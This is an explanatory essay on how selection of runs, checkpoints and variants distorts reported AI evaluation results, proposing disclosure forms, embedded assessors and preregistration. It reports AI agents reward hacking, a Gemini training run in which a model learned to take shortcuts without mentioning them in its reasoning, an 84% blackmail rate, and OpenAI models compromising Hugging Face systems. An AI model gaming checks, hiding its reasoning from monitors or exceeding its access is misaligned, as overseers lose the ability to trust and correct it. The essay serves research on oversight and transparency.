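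An agent could look successful on this task without reading any labels, by picking the best of many useless models. The smallest version had 20 public test rows, so a useless model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of ten such models would score about 67% on average, and the best of a hundred about 78%. On the largest version, which had 20,000 test rows, the best of a hundred would score only about 51%.

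Prasad and colleagues also compared hacking runs with other runs of the same agent under the same conditions. The hacking runs tended to contain more experiments marked "keep". A randomly chosen hacking run has more of them than a randomly chosen non-hacking run about 76% of the time. Since the rule was to keep whatever raised the score, an agent that had found a shortcut would also have more to keep, so this doesn't show that keeping experiments leads to hacking.

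Telling the agents to reject invalid improvements reduced the average hacking rate only slightly, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from one agent, GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. In a smaller test, the researchers asked agents to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and never to keep an invalid one. Agents hacked in 56.3% of the runs that logged any experiments, compared with 55.6% without the labels. A written exclusion rule does little if whoever applies it has a reason to be lenient.

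The choice of which runs to count changed the results here too. Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. It hacked in 20.8% of all its runs, but in 46.8% of the runs in which it logged experiments.

AI agents have an advantage over human researchers because they usually leave a complete log, while many people don't write down their failed attempts. Anyone with access to an agent's log can use it to count the attempts the agent made to get its best result, but readers of the published result only benefit if someone does this and reports the number.

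### A penalty that Google applied by accident

Some changes in how often a model appears to cheat come from training, not from the selection of checkpoints, seeds or runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

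The penalty lowered the reward for individual answers, so each update made the model a little less likely to write about shortcuts. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them. If Google had instead trained several models and dropped those that discussed shortcuts, the remaining models would be exactly as training had left them. Dropping models could raise the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned only if some runs already hid their shortcuts more than others did.

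If a company reports that its model rarely discusses shortcuts, the model may rarely take them, the company may have dropped the runs that discussed them, or training may have taught the model not to mention them. These can look the same from outside. Google could tell the difference only because it could identify shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them. The accident also makes later selection less reliable, since a team that screens runs by reading the model's reasoning will miss more of the cheating.

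Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic disclosed that an incident may have inadvertently influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning, and gave the details in a separate risk report. Outsiders know about both problems because the companies chose to describe them.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

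Companies can also try out many models in public without revealing which ones are theirs. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, which determines each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private variants there and withhold the scores they didn't like. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models.

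If 27 variants were equally good, we would expect the highest scorer to land 2.0 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. The leaderboard's operators replied that they publish scores only for models that companies release, and that testing variants helps companies find the one people like best. This fairly answers part of the criticism, because new votes on the released model will remove the effect of luck, as a retest does, and users benefit from the choice if one variant really is better.

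However, new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. If voters prefer long or flattering answers, a company with 27 attempts can find the variant that pleases them most, and that variant will keep its lead no matter how many people vote. A competitor with one attempt can't do this. Readers also can't infer much from the rating about Meta's training methods in general, because they don't see how the other variants scored.

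### What outsiders cannot infer

In the sections of its four cards that explain model versions, Anthropic does not report how many training runs it started and abandoned. A checkpoint count would not show this, because one run can produce many checkpoints.

Suppose two companies publish identical cards, each for a model that passed every test, but one company trained only that model while the other trained four, the first three of which failed. In the earlier thought experiment about retraining until a model passes, three failures can lower the chance that the released model is aligned from 50% to as little as 0.14%, depending on how much the attempts have in common. A reader who doesn't know about the failures can't make this adjustment.

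For the same reason, readers can't learn from a card how often a recipe leads to reward hacking. Anthropic's rates per training episode come close, but they describe the training of one released model. Another model trained with the same recipe might hack far more or not at all, as the repeated experiments with small models showed. Readers also can't work out how much a test's results influenced the model without knowing how often the developers looked at those results and what they changed afterwards.

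None of this implies that the companies are hiding bad results. Anthropic voluntarily published Apollo's advice against deployment, the 84% blackmail rate and the failure of its own 24-hour review, which a company that wanted only to look good would have left out. But a company that discloses many failures may have had more of them than its competitors or may be more candid, and readers can't tell which from the cards alone. People with access to the training records could find out, such as the outside assessors Anthropic and OpenAI began to embed in late 2026.

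## Reporting every run, exclusion and checkpoint

System cards leave out how many runs the developer started, which ones it dropped and why, and how it chose the version it released. A developer could state this in a few lines. Medicine and machine learning already have reporting tools that would cover some of this information.

### Tools that already exist

Medical journals generally expect a clinical trial report to include a participant flow diagram, which is part of the CONSORT reporting standard. The diagram shows how many people entered each group, how many left at each later stage, and why. If a trial began with 100 people in each group but the final analysis covers 95 in one and 60 in the other, readers can see that many more people left the second group, perhaps because of side effects.

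Training runs could have the same kind of diagram. The imagined team described at the outset launched five runs at each of four learning rates and dropped nine of the twenty. Its losses might have looked like this:

| Learning rate | Launched | Machine failure | Gibberish | Visible hacking | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
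| Highest | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Suppose the run in the paper used the third learning rate. Only two of the five runs at that setting survived, which a reader couldn't tell from one row in a results table. Counts of surviving runs matter even more when a paper compares methods. In *hacktrace*, for example, they would let readers see that the penalty for cheating helped, even if the paper left out every hacked run.

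In the main analysis of a drug trial, statisticians usually keep participants in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. The equivalent for training is to average over every run launched. Hacked and collapsed runs are easy to include because they have final scores, but a run that ended with a machine failure has none, so the team has to explain how it handled the missing score.

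A flow diagram covers the runs a team launched but not the settings it could have tried. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines a more complete record, the log of a hyperparameter search. The log contains everything needed to repeat the search, including the code, the seeds, the range of settings, all the measurements and the total time.

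The range of settings searched can change which method looks best. One experiment compared several update rules for training an image classifier, including SGD and Adam. When only the learning rate was tuned, SGD did better than Adam. When a second Adam setting was also tuned, all the rules did about equally well. Confidence intervals did not reveal this, because they describe the results of one search, not what another search would have found.

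Cooper and colleagues model the worst case as a demon that can run any search, erase some of the logs and hand over the rest. The demon represents bad luck and arbitrary choices rather than a dishonest researcher. A team that drops "broken" runs without recording them also erases logs, whatever its intentions. Cooper and colleagues prove that a modified random search cannot lead to contradictory conclusions within a fixed computing budget, although its conclusion may still be wrong.

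Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for each search budget instead of a single best score. If N runs have scores v_1 to v_N, in rising order, the estimate for a budget of n runs is

E_n = Σ_i v_i · [ (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n ]

Sahu and Pandey's five attempts to teach a model one click give an expected best score of 0.53 for one run, 0.72 for two and 0.83 for five. (The averages given earlier for these runs were slightly higher because they didn't count any run twice.) A rival method that always scores 0.70 would be the better choice for someone who can do only one run, but not for someone who can do two or more. Comparing only the best scores, 0.86 and 0.70, would hide this.

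The curve includes only the runs that were kept, so dropping weak runs raises it and can make a reward hack look like progress.

In *reforms*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) present the REFORMS checklist, whose 32 questions in eight modules cover a whole study, from its goals, data quality and modeling decisions to data leakage, uncertainty and limitations. They wrote it for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how predictable children's lives are. Research on training methods is outside its scope, though they think parts of it could help there. The imagined team would have to explain its modeling decisions and uncertainty to complete the checklist, but no module is devoted to abandoned runs. Kapoor and colleagues removed questions that would apply to only a few studies, because a long checklist takes up researchers' time. A form for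 reinforcement learning should be short for the same reason.

### A disclosure form

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. A fixed set of fields would at least give auditors something definite to check. The form below combines the tools just described and is not an existing standard. The counts are the imagined team's, and the other entries are invented.

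| Field | Entry for the imagined team |
|---|---|
| Runs launched, finished and dropped | 20 launched, 18 finished. 9 dropped: machine failure (2), gibberish (1), visible hacking (6). |
| Hacking rate over all runs, including dropped ones | 6 of 18 finished runs, and 2 of 4 at the reported learning rate. The check catches 80% of hacks that the team planted to test it. |
| Selection rule | Highest benchmark score among 110 checkpoints of the 11 remaining runs. The team adopted the rule after seeing some results. |
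| Scores at the chosen and last checkpoints | Chosen checkpoint: 62%. Last checkpoint of the same run: 55%. Average last checkpoint of the 4 finished runs at this learning rate: 45%. |
| How often the team consulted each test | Benchmark: 110 times during selection. Hacking check: daily on every run, with two changes to the task mix during earlier pilot runs. |
| Held-out tests | 500 new questions, used once, with the benchmark's scoring program: 62% falls to 57%. No held-out check for hacking. |

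Without the form, the paper would report a score of 62% and not mention hacking. Many readers would conclude that the method rarely produces hacks, although a third of the finished runs hacked visibly. The two runs lost to machine failures can't change that rate by much. Over all twenty runs, it would be 30% if neither had visibly hacked and 40% if both had.

At the reported learning rate, two of the four finished runs showed reward hacking, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The form therefore also shows how little the team knows about how often its recommended recipe leads to hacking. The lowest learning rate had no visible hacks in four runs, but chance alone would produce a difference this large 43% of the time, so recommending that setting as safe would be premature.

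Users of the released model should expect about 57%, its score on new questions, rather than 62%. Anyone who trains a new model with the same recipe should expect a score closer to 45%, with a wide margin of error. The score also fell from 62% at the chosen checkpoint to 55% at the last one, so it would be unfair to compare the 62% with a rival model's score at the end of training.

The last two fields affect how much readers should trust the others. Here they show that the team changed its task mix twice in response to the hacking check, so a clean result from that check is weaker evidence.

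### Hacks that no check caught

Three of the team's eleven remaining runs contain hacks that its check missed, and the form doesn't mention these hacks. Every entry would be the same whether or not the reported run is one of the three. A reader couldn't detect the hack from the run's 57% on new questions, because the same scoring program produced that figure. The reader could tell from the last field that nobody ran a second check, but not what one would have found.

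The detection rate on planted hacks gives a rough correction for missed hacks. With six visible hacks and an 80% detection rate, the estimated total is 7.5 hacked runs, which leaves about 1.5 among the eleven remaining runs. The true number among those eleven is three. The correction will often be too small, since a team can only plant hacks it has thought of, and its check probably catches those best.

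Keeping the dropped runs would let someone re-examine them later with a better check. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter model takes up 8 gigabytes, so ten checkpoints from each of twenty runs would need 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same archive would need 400 terabytes. The developer of a model that large could keep only the chosen and last checkpoints and a sample of answers from each stage of training.

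### Who could check the entries

A team that had erased the six hacked runs could write "14 launched", and readers could not tell. One way to check is to compare the form with the computing bills. If each run takes 500 GPU-hours, twenty runs take 10,000, and a form that lists fourteen leaves 3,000 unexplained. This works best for a project with its own account. In a large company, where many projects share machines, someone inside would have to match the bills to the runs.

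Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can redact non-public information, and its announcement gives compute and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive, which could easily include the number of abandoned runs.

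METR's first reports show how this works in practice. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's access still gave readers a judgment they couldn't have got from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

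In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research and METR in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The last column of the table is a judgment about which parts of the form each group could check.

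| Assessor at OpenAI | Relevant access | Limits on publication | What it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Checkpoints, answers and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Hacking and scores over the course of one run |
| Apollo Research | Selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently | Whether test results led to changes in training |
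| Transluce | Selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | What the tests cover and miss |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The published terms don't include a count of runs launched and abandoned. METR's access to the largest run could reveal a lot about when hacking began and which checkpoints contained it, but a single run can't show how often the recipe leads to hacking.

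These arrangements go beyond testing a finished model. During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught such an incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Critics doubt that the access is deep enough. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. Access to messages matters for checking a disclosure form, because an informal decision to drop a run may be recorded only in a chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

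By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying training, evaluations and internal use. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research now says that OpenAI interprets the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterization. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo had secured the right to describe the limits of its work publicly.

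Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend much broader terms. Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work. They would work continuously, checking for problems such as reward hacking throughout a model's life, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and assessors would state whether any redactions affected their conclusions.

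However, Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. A company could then report assessments selectively, by starting several and withdrawing from those that went badly, so that readers would see only favorable results. At a minimum, assessors would need the right to announce each assessment when it begins.

### Cost and secrecy

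Filling in the form takes little effort if the training software logs every launch automatically. Testing the dropped runs takes more work, but usually far less compute than training them did. Outside verification takes the most work. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, took one person three weeks and covered only some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. That person found previously unknown flaws, including one that METR considered very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Few organizations can do such work, and time spent on it leaves less for other evaluations.

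Companies have more reason than academics to object that full reporting would reveal secrets. Competitors could use the number and size of a company's runs to work out how much computing power it used and perhaps how reliable its methods are. Publishing only the hacking rate can still reveal the number of runs, because anyone can work out from a rate of 33% with a 95% interval from 13% to 59% that the company tested 18. The company could instead publish a range, such as "10 to 30 runs, of which 20% to 40% hacked", and show the exact figures to an assessor, who would confirm that the range is correct. The selection rule and the score at the last checkpoint reveal much less, so companies have less reason to keep them secret.

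### What counts as a run

A developer can also change the reported hacking rate by changing what it counts. Suppose a company trains a model, finds that it hacks, returns to an earlier checkpoint, changes the reward and continues. It does this three times, and on the fourth attempt the model doesn't hack. The hacking rate is 0 out of 1 if the company counts all of this as one run, and 3 out of 4 if it counts each attempt as a branch. The second figure is more informative, since the company changed the recipe after each failure. The company should still report the branches separately, because each used a different recipe.

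Simple conventions would remove most of the ambiguity in counting runs. A run that resumes with the same settings after a machine failure is the same run. A change to the reward, the tasks or the hyperparameters starts a new branch. Very short launches that only test whether the program works can go on a separate line, as long as the developer sets the cutoff by number of steps and not by result.

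Pilot runs are harder to classify. The imagined team changed its task mix twice during pilots that aren't among its twenty runs, and some of those pilots may have shown reward hacking. The team can reasonably leave them out when estimating how often the final recipe leads to hacking, but not when judging how much the hacking check influenced that recipe. It should therefore report the pilots on a separate line.

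### When honest developers look worse

Imagine two companies whose recipes both lead to hacking in 30% of runs. One has a check that catches 80% of hacked runs, so it reports a hacking rate of 24%. The other's check catches 50%, so it reports 15%. A buyer who compares only the reported rates would prefer the company with the worse check. The form therefore puts the detection rate next to the hacking rate. Dividing the reported hacking rate by the detection rate gives 30% for both companies, provided the checks raise no false alarms and the detection rates are accurate. But if each company measures its detection rate on hacks it planted itself, the one whose hacks are easier to catch will report a higher rate, so an outside group should supply the hacks.

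A company that publishes nothing avoids the comparison. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about voluntary assessments, which can expose well-meaning developers to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that stay out. They fear this could discourage companies from taking part, although a developer might also gain trust by showing how it deals with its failures. Readers could treat an empty field as a bad sign, but that puts pressure on companies only if most of their competitors have filled theirs in.

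Conferences and journals could require the form for academic papers much sooner than governments could require it of companies. Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that checklists have improved reporting in other fields. Reviewers would have to judge a paper on whether its counts are complete and support its conclusions, and not penalize it for reporting six hacked runs. Otherwise researchers would soon learn to search less carefully for hacks.

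## Preregistering a reinforcement-learning experiment

A disclosure form can show that a team adopted its selection rule after seeing some results, but by then the choice has affected the numbers in the paper. Preregistration is meant to prevent such late choices. Before seeing any results, researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and exclusion rules, which readers can compare with the paper.

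### The record in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later teams, and none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publication, which meant naming the main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so many of those teams might have reported a success if they could have chosen the outcome afterwards. Other changes around 2000, such as a shortage of effective new heart drugs, may explain part of the drop.

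Results in psychology are mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. In an earlier comparison that the paper cites, only 44% of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data.

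Weak enforcement may explain why ordinary preregistration seems to do less. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that only two had followed their plans completely. Nine disclosed none of their deviations. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that many medical research teams changed their main outcome after the trial had started, and that such changes were associated with significant results.

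### Can researchers plan exploration?

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale, including at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021 (*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023). In natural language processing, *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed questions for researchers to answer in advance and argued for registered reports. Preregistration was still uncommon in the field in 2026, according to *TypedCSIP* (2026), a preregistered study of a classifier for conflicts between Chinese laws.

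Researchers who don't yet know the best learning rate can preregister how they will choose it. Bell and Kampman suggest this in reply to the common objection that much of machine learning is exploration, so a learning rate named in advance would be a guess. For example, a team could commit to trying four learning rates with five seeds each and keeping the one with the highest average validation score. It could also explore freely first, then register a separate experiment to test what it found.

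This answers the objection for tuning but not for surprises, because a team can't write a rule for a kind of cheating that nobody has imagined. The team can only decide in advance how to report such a discovery.

### A template for experiments with AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioral experiments in which language models take the place of human participants. Researchers using it record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. They also disclose their pilot work, such as how many prompts they tried before choosing one. If later stages depend on earlier results, they write down the decision rules in advance.

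To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to be pulled toward a number seen earlier. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people typically do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a robustness check.

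Vaccaro argues that the reason to preregister cheap experiments is that they are easy to repeat until one works. This is a reply to some economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case, because training runs take a lot of compute but testing another checkpoint takes little.

Vaccaro also considers the argument that publishing code is enough. Code lets others repeat the final experiment, but it doesn't reveal the versions the researchers abandoned. The case for preregistration is somewhat weaker than Vaccaro suggests. The paper cites van den Akker and colleagues as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but that study found neither.

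### Testing a model that does not exist yet

A dishonest or forgetful researcher can run an experiment first and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to rule this out. The researcher registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the test on the first qualifying model released. Outsiders can't adjust a prompt to get the answer they want from a model they can't use yet.

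Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and they assumed that none were. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the correct answer should be the second day about half the time. They used 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some slanted toward a false conclusion. They counted a result as false if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

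They tested 14 existing models and preregistered the rest of the study on March 25, 2026. Six qualifying models came out afterwards. The first, Grok 4.20, provided the confirmatory test, and the other five served as follow-ups. Seven setups had produced false results with GPT-5.4, the most recent of the earlier models, but six of them did not with Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models, but using it did not exaggerate the change. With GPT-5.3, the most recent model on the list, none of five false results would have carried over to Grok 4.20.

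Part of this protection probably comes from removing lucky results, as any retest does. Someone guessing at random on 100 diary pairs has a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53% of the time. If every false result on that task had been due to luck, about 69% would have disappeared with the next model, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues measured across all their models. Only two of those 44 false results reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance with 100 answers.

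The review task gives better evidence that switching to a new model also removes quirks of the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI-generated when given them in batches of ten, while the next model labelled none.

A team studying a training method could do the same by registering the method and then applying it to the next open model that qualifies. The median wait between releases in the study was about ten days. But a flaw in the scoring program could reward the same cheating in any model, including a new one.

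### Selection that exaggerated a danger

Researchers can also select results that make a model look worse. GPT-4o's misalignment rate of about 20% after training on insecure code came from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose those questions after the fact because they elicited interesting behavior. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was about 6%.

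The lower figure still supports the finding that narrow training can cause broader misalignment, and choosing vivid examples is a reasonable way to demonstrate a new phenomenon. But 20% is more than three times the rate on the preregistered questions, so using it to estimate how often such a model misbehaves would overstate the problem. Reporting only the seed or task with the most cheating could exaggerate reward hacking in the same way.

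### A preregistered test of a reward-hacking remedy

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of preregistration in reinforcement learning in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They studied how to use a limited number of thorough checks on models that could fool a basic test but not a more thorough one. Before starting each comparison, they recorded its recipes, main metric and decision rule in a dated log.

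For 16 runs, Li and colleagues also registered a forecast of whether a remedy would suppress hacking. They defined success as hacks in fewer than 2% of answers over the last ten steps, and failure as hacks in at least 10%. Thirteen forecasts were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, at 2.19%, 3.44% and 7.9%. If they had chosen a single threshold of 5% afterwards, all 16 forecasts would have counted as right. Someone who always predicted success would have been right 10 times under the registered thresholds.

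The experiments also show why one run isn't enough. One remedy was to check every passing answer thoroughly and give each detected hack the same reward as an ordinary failure. In three seeds, it left hacking at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%. By the thresholds for the forecasts, the remedy failed in the first seed, succeeded in the second and did neither in the third.

Another comparison gave differences of −4.2, −0.4 and +3.0 points in three seeds, which was too noisy to be conclusive. Li and colleagues then registered and ran a new version with twice as many problems per step. The result again showed no clear difference (p = 0.21). Because they report both attempts, readers know that the second followed an inconclusive first one.

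A private log is weaker evidence than a public registration. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) published digital fingerprints of its plans, which would change if anyone edited the files. The paper acknowledges that readers can use these to check what a plan contained but not when it was written. A registration site such as OSF or AsPredicted provides a date that doesn't depend on the researchers' word.

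### A sample plan

The plan below draws on the practices and results described so far, but it is not an existing standard. It is for a hypothetical study of whether penalizing detected cheating prevents reward hacking on programming problems.

| Part of the plan | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The penalty cuts the share of hacked runs from about 70% to about 20%. |
| Seeds | 20 with the penalty and 20 without, and no extra seeds later. |
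| Last step | Step 400 for every run, twice the latest onset of hacking in pilot runs. |
| Definition of a hack | An answer that earns the reward for passing but fails the full tests. The team separately counts answers that contain their own test function. |
| Hacked run | At least 10% of answers in the last 20 steps are hacks. Runs between 2% and 10% also get their own line in the results. |
| Detector threshold | A second detector looks for cheating that the full tests miss. It flags scores that only 1% of honest pilot answers exceed. |
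| Exclusions | No run is dropped because of its results. Collapsed runs stay in, and unreadable answers count as wrong. |
| Checkpoint | The last one. The team saves a copy every 50 steps and also reports the copy with the best validation score. |
| Main metric | Share of problems solved with the loophole closed. |
| Final test | 500 new problems that someone outside the team keeps sealed until all runs end. |
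| Deviations | A public, dated log that notes which results the team had seen before each change. |

The team will call the penalty a success only if significantly fewer runs hack and the main metric rises by at least 3 points during training. Requiring both prevents the team from emphasizing whichever result looks better. It also guards against crediting the penalty when agents don't hack only because they learned too little. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no reward hacking in some short runs, but cautions that the agents may not have learned enough to be able to hack.

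The predicted rates of hacking determine how many seeds are needed. (The sample-size formula given earlier is for average scores, not counts of hacked runs.) If the true rates are 70% and 20%, twenty seeds per recipe will give a significant difference by Fisher's exact test in 85% of experiments, but ten seeds will do so in only 43%. The *hacktrace* experiment described earlier had ten seeds per recipe, and its difference of seven hacked runs against two has a p-value of 0.07.

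*TypedCSIP* fixed its number of runs at 18, ruled out extensions and derived its seeds from the hash of the registered file. Before registering, a team could still change a comma in the plan to get new seeds, train privately, and repeat until it liked the results. It would be safer to derive the seeds from a public random number drawn after registration, such as the next day's lottery numbers.

Li and colleagues found that one heavy penalty cut hacking to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, but the rate rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. When they continued training, it reached 44.9% within ten more steps. A team free to choose its last step could have stopped at step 20 and reported that the penalty worked.

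The reported rate of hacking also depends on how a hack is defined. In the random groups of answers that Li and colleagues checked, 36% to 52% of late answers were hacks in the strict sense, but 84% to 95% contained the model's own test function, including many that also solved the problem. A team that had not chosen its definition in advance could report either range.

*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, departed from its registered plan in two ways that affected GPT-5.2's result. The plan was to exclude empty answers and average the scores for each scenario, but the main analysis scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful and used the individual scores. The paper presents the registered and actual analyses side by side, and GPT-5.2's result was not significant under the registered rules (p = 0.08).

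The team should also test the checkpoint-saving code before training begins. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), the program saved models at different points from those in the plan, so the researchers lacked the checkpoints they needed for the registered comparison. They called the study exploratory because of this and other deviations.

### Crashes and newly discovered hacks

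If a machine fails, the team should resume the run from its last checkpoint with the same settings. Restarting from the beginning with the same seed can give a very different result, as Sahu and Pandey found. The team should therefore log every launch and state in the plan how it will count runs it can't recover.

A cautious rule is to count lost runs as hacked if they used the penalty and as not hacked otherwise. Suppose 14 of 20 runs show hacking without the penalty and 4 of 20 with it. If the team lost two of the other 16 penalty runs, the comparison would be 14 against 6, which is still significant (p = 0.03). If it lost three, the comparison would be 14 against 7, which is not (p = 0.06).

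Hacks discovered during the experiment are harder to handle. For example, someone may notice halfway through that models have found a copy of the full tests, so their cheating counts as success under the registered definition. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) discusses a similar problem in an economics experiment whose registered main outcome was daily net savings. Participants made large withdrawals just before the study ended, which distorted the measure.

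The team should report the result under the registered definition, then apply a new definition to every run, ideally without knowing which runs had the penalty. The second result is exploratory, but readers may reasonably trust it more if the registered measure has clearly failed. If the leak affects the whole environment, the team can fix it, register a new version and restart all forty runs, while still reporting what happened in the first.

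The second detector may also miss new hacks. To check, people could read 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers from runs that look clean. If none of the 300 is a hack, the true share among such answers is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the readers can recognize hacks.

### Cost

Writing the plan takes little effort compared with training. The forty runs would take about 1,100 GPU-hours if each took about 28, the average for Deng and colleagues' runs.

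A staged plan can reduce the number of training runs. The team could register a rule to train ten seeds per recipe first and stop if at least as many runs hack with the penalty as without it. If the penalty has no effect and 70% of runs hack either way, the team will stop halfway about 60% of the time. If the penalty cuts hacking from 70% to 20%, the team will stop by mistake only about 1% of the time. If the team also plans to stop early for a good result, it needs to adjust the significance test, because two chances to succeed raise the false-positive rate.

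Nobody is likely to train a frontier model forty times for such a study. A company could instead register the selection rule and a forecast for its next large run, as Li and colleagues did for small runs. A public series of these forecasts would show how well the company understands its own training, provided it also reports the runs it abandons.

### Reusable held-out tests as an alternative

Researchers who don't want to fix their plans in advance can instead limit what they learn from the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues' procedure, described earlier, lets a team consult that data repeatedly while revealing little about it. The team can follow unexpected results and change its methods as it goes, which is an advantage over preregistration in exploratory work.

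The method works best on large tests with fixed scoring. On a language-model benchmark with a few hundred questions, the added noise would hide most real improvements. Vaccaro notes that behavioral experiments with AI agents often have no test set to hold back, because the experiment is the evaluation.

A reusable test also doesn't stop a team from choosing which runs to report. It prevents the team from fitting its model to particular questions, but the team can still drop the seeds that produced reward hacking. To prevent that, someone would have to hold back whole runs and release only noisy summaries of them. With twenty runs, enough noise to hide any single run would also hide all but large effects. A reusable test doesn't correct a flawed scoring program either.

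The two methods work well in sequence. A team can use a reusable test while it develops a remedy, then register the final version and evaluate it with new seeds and a sealed test that uses different scoring.
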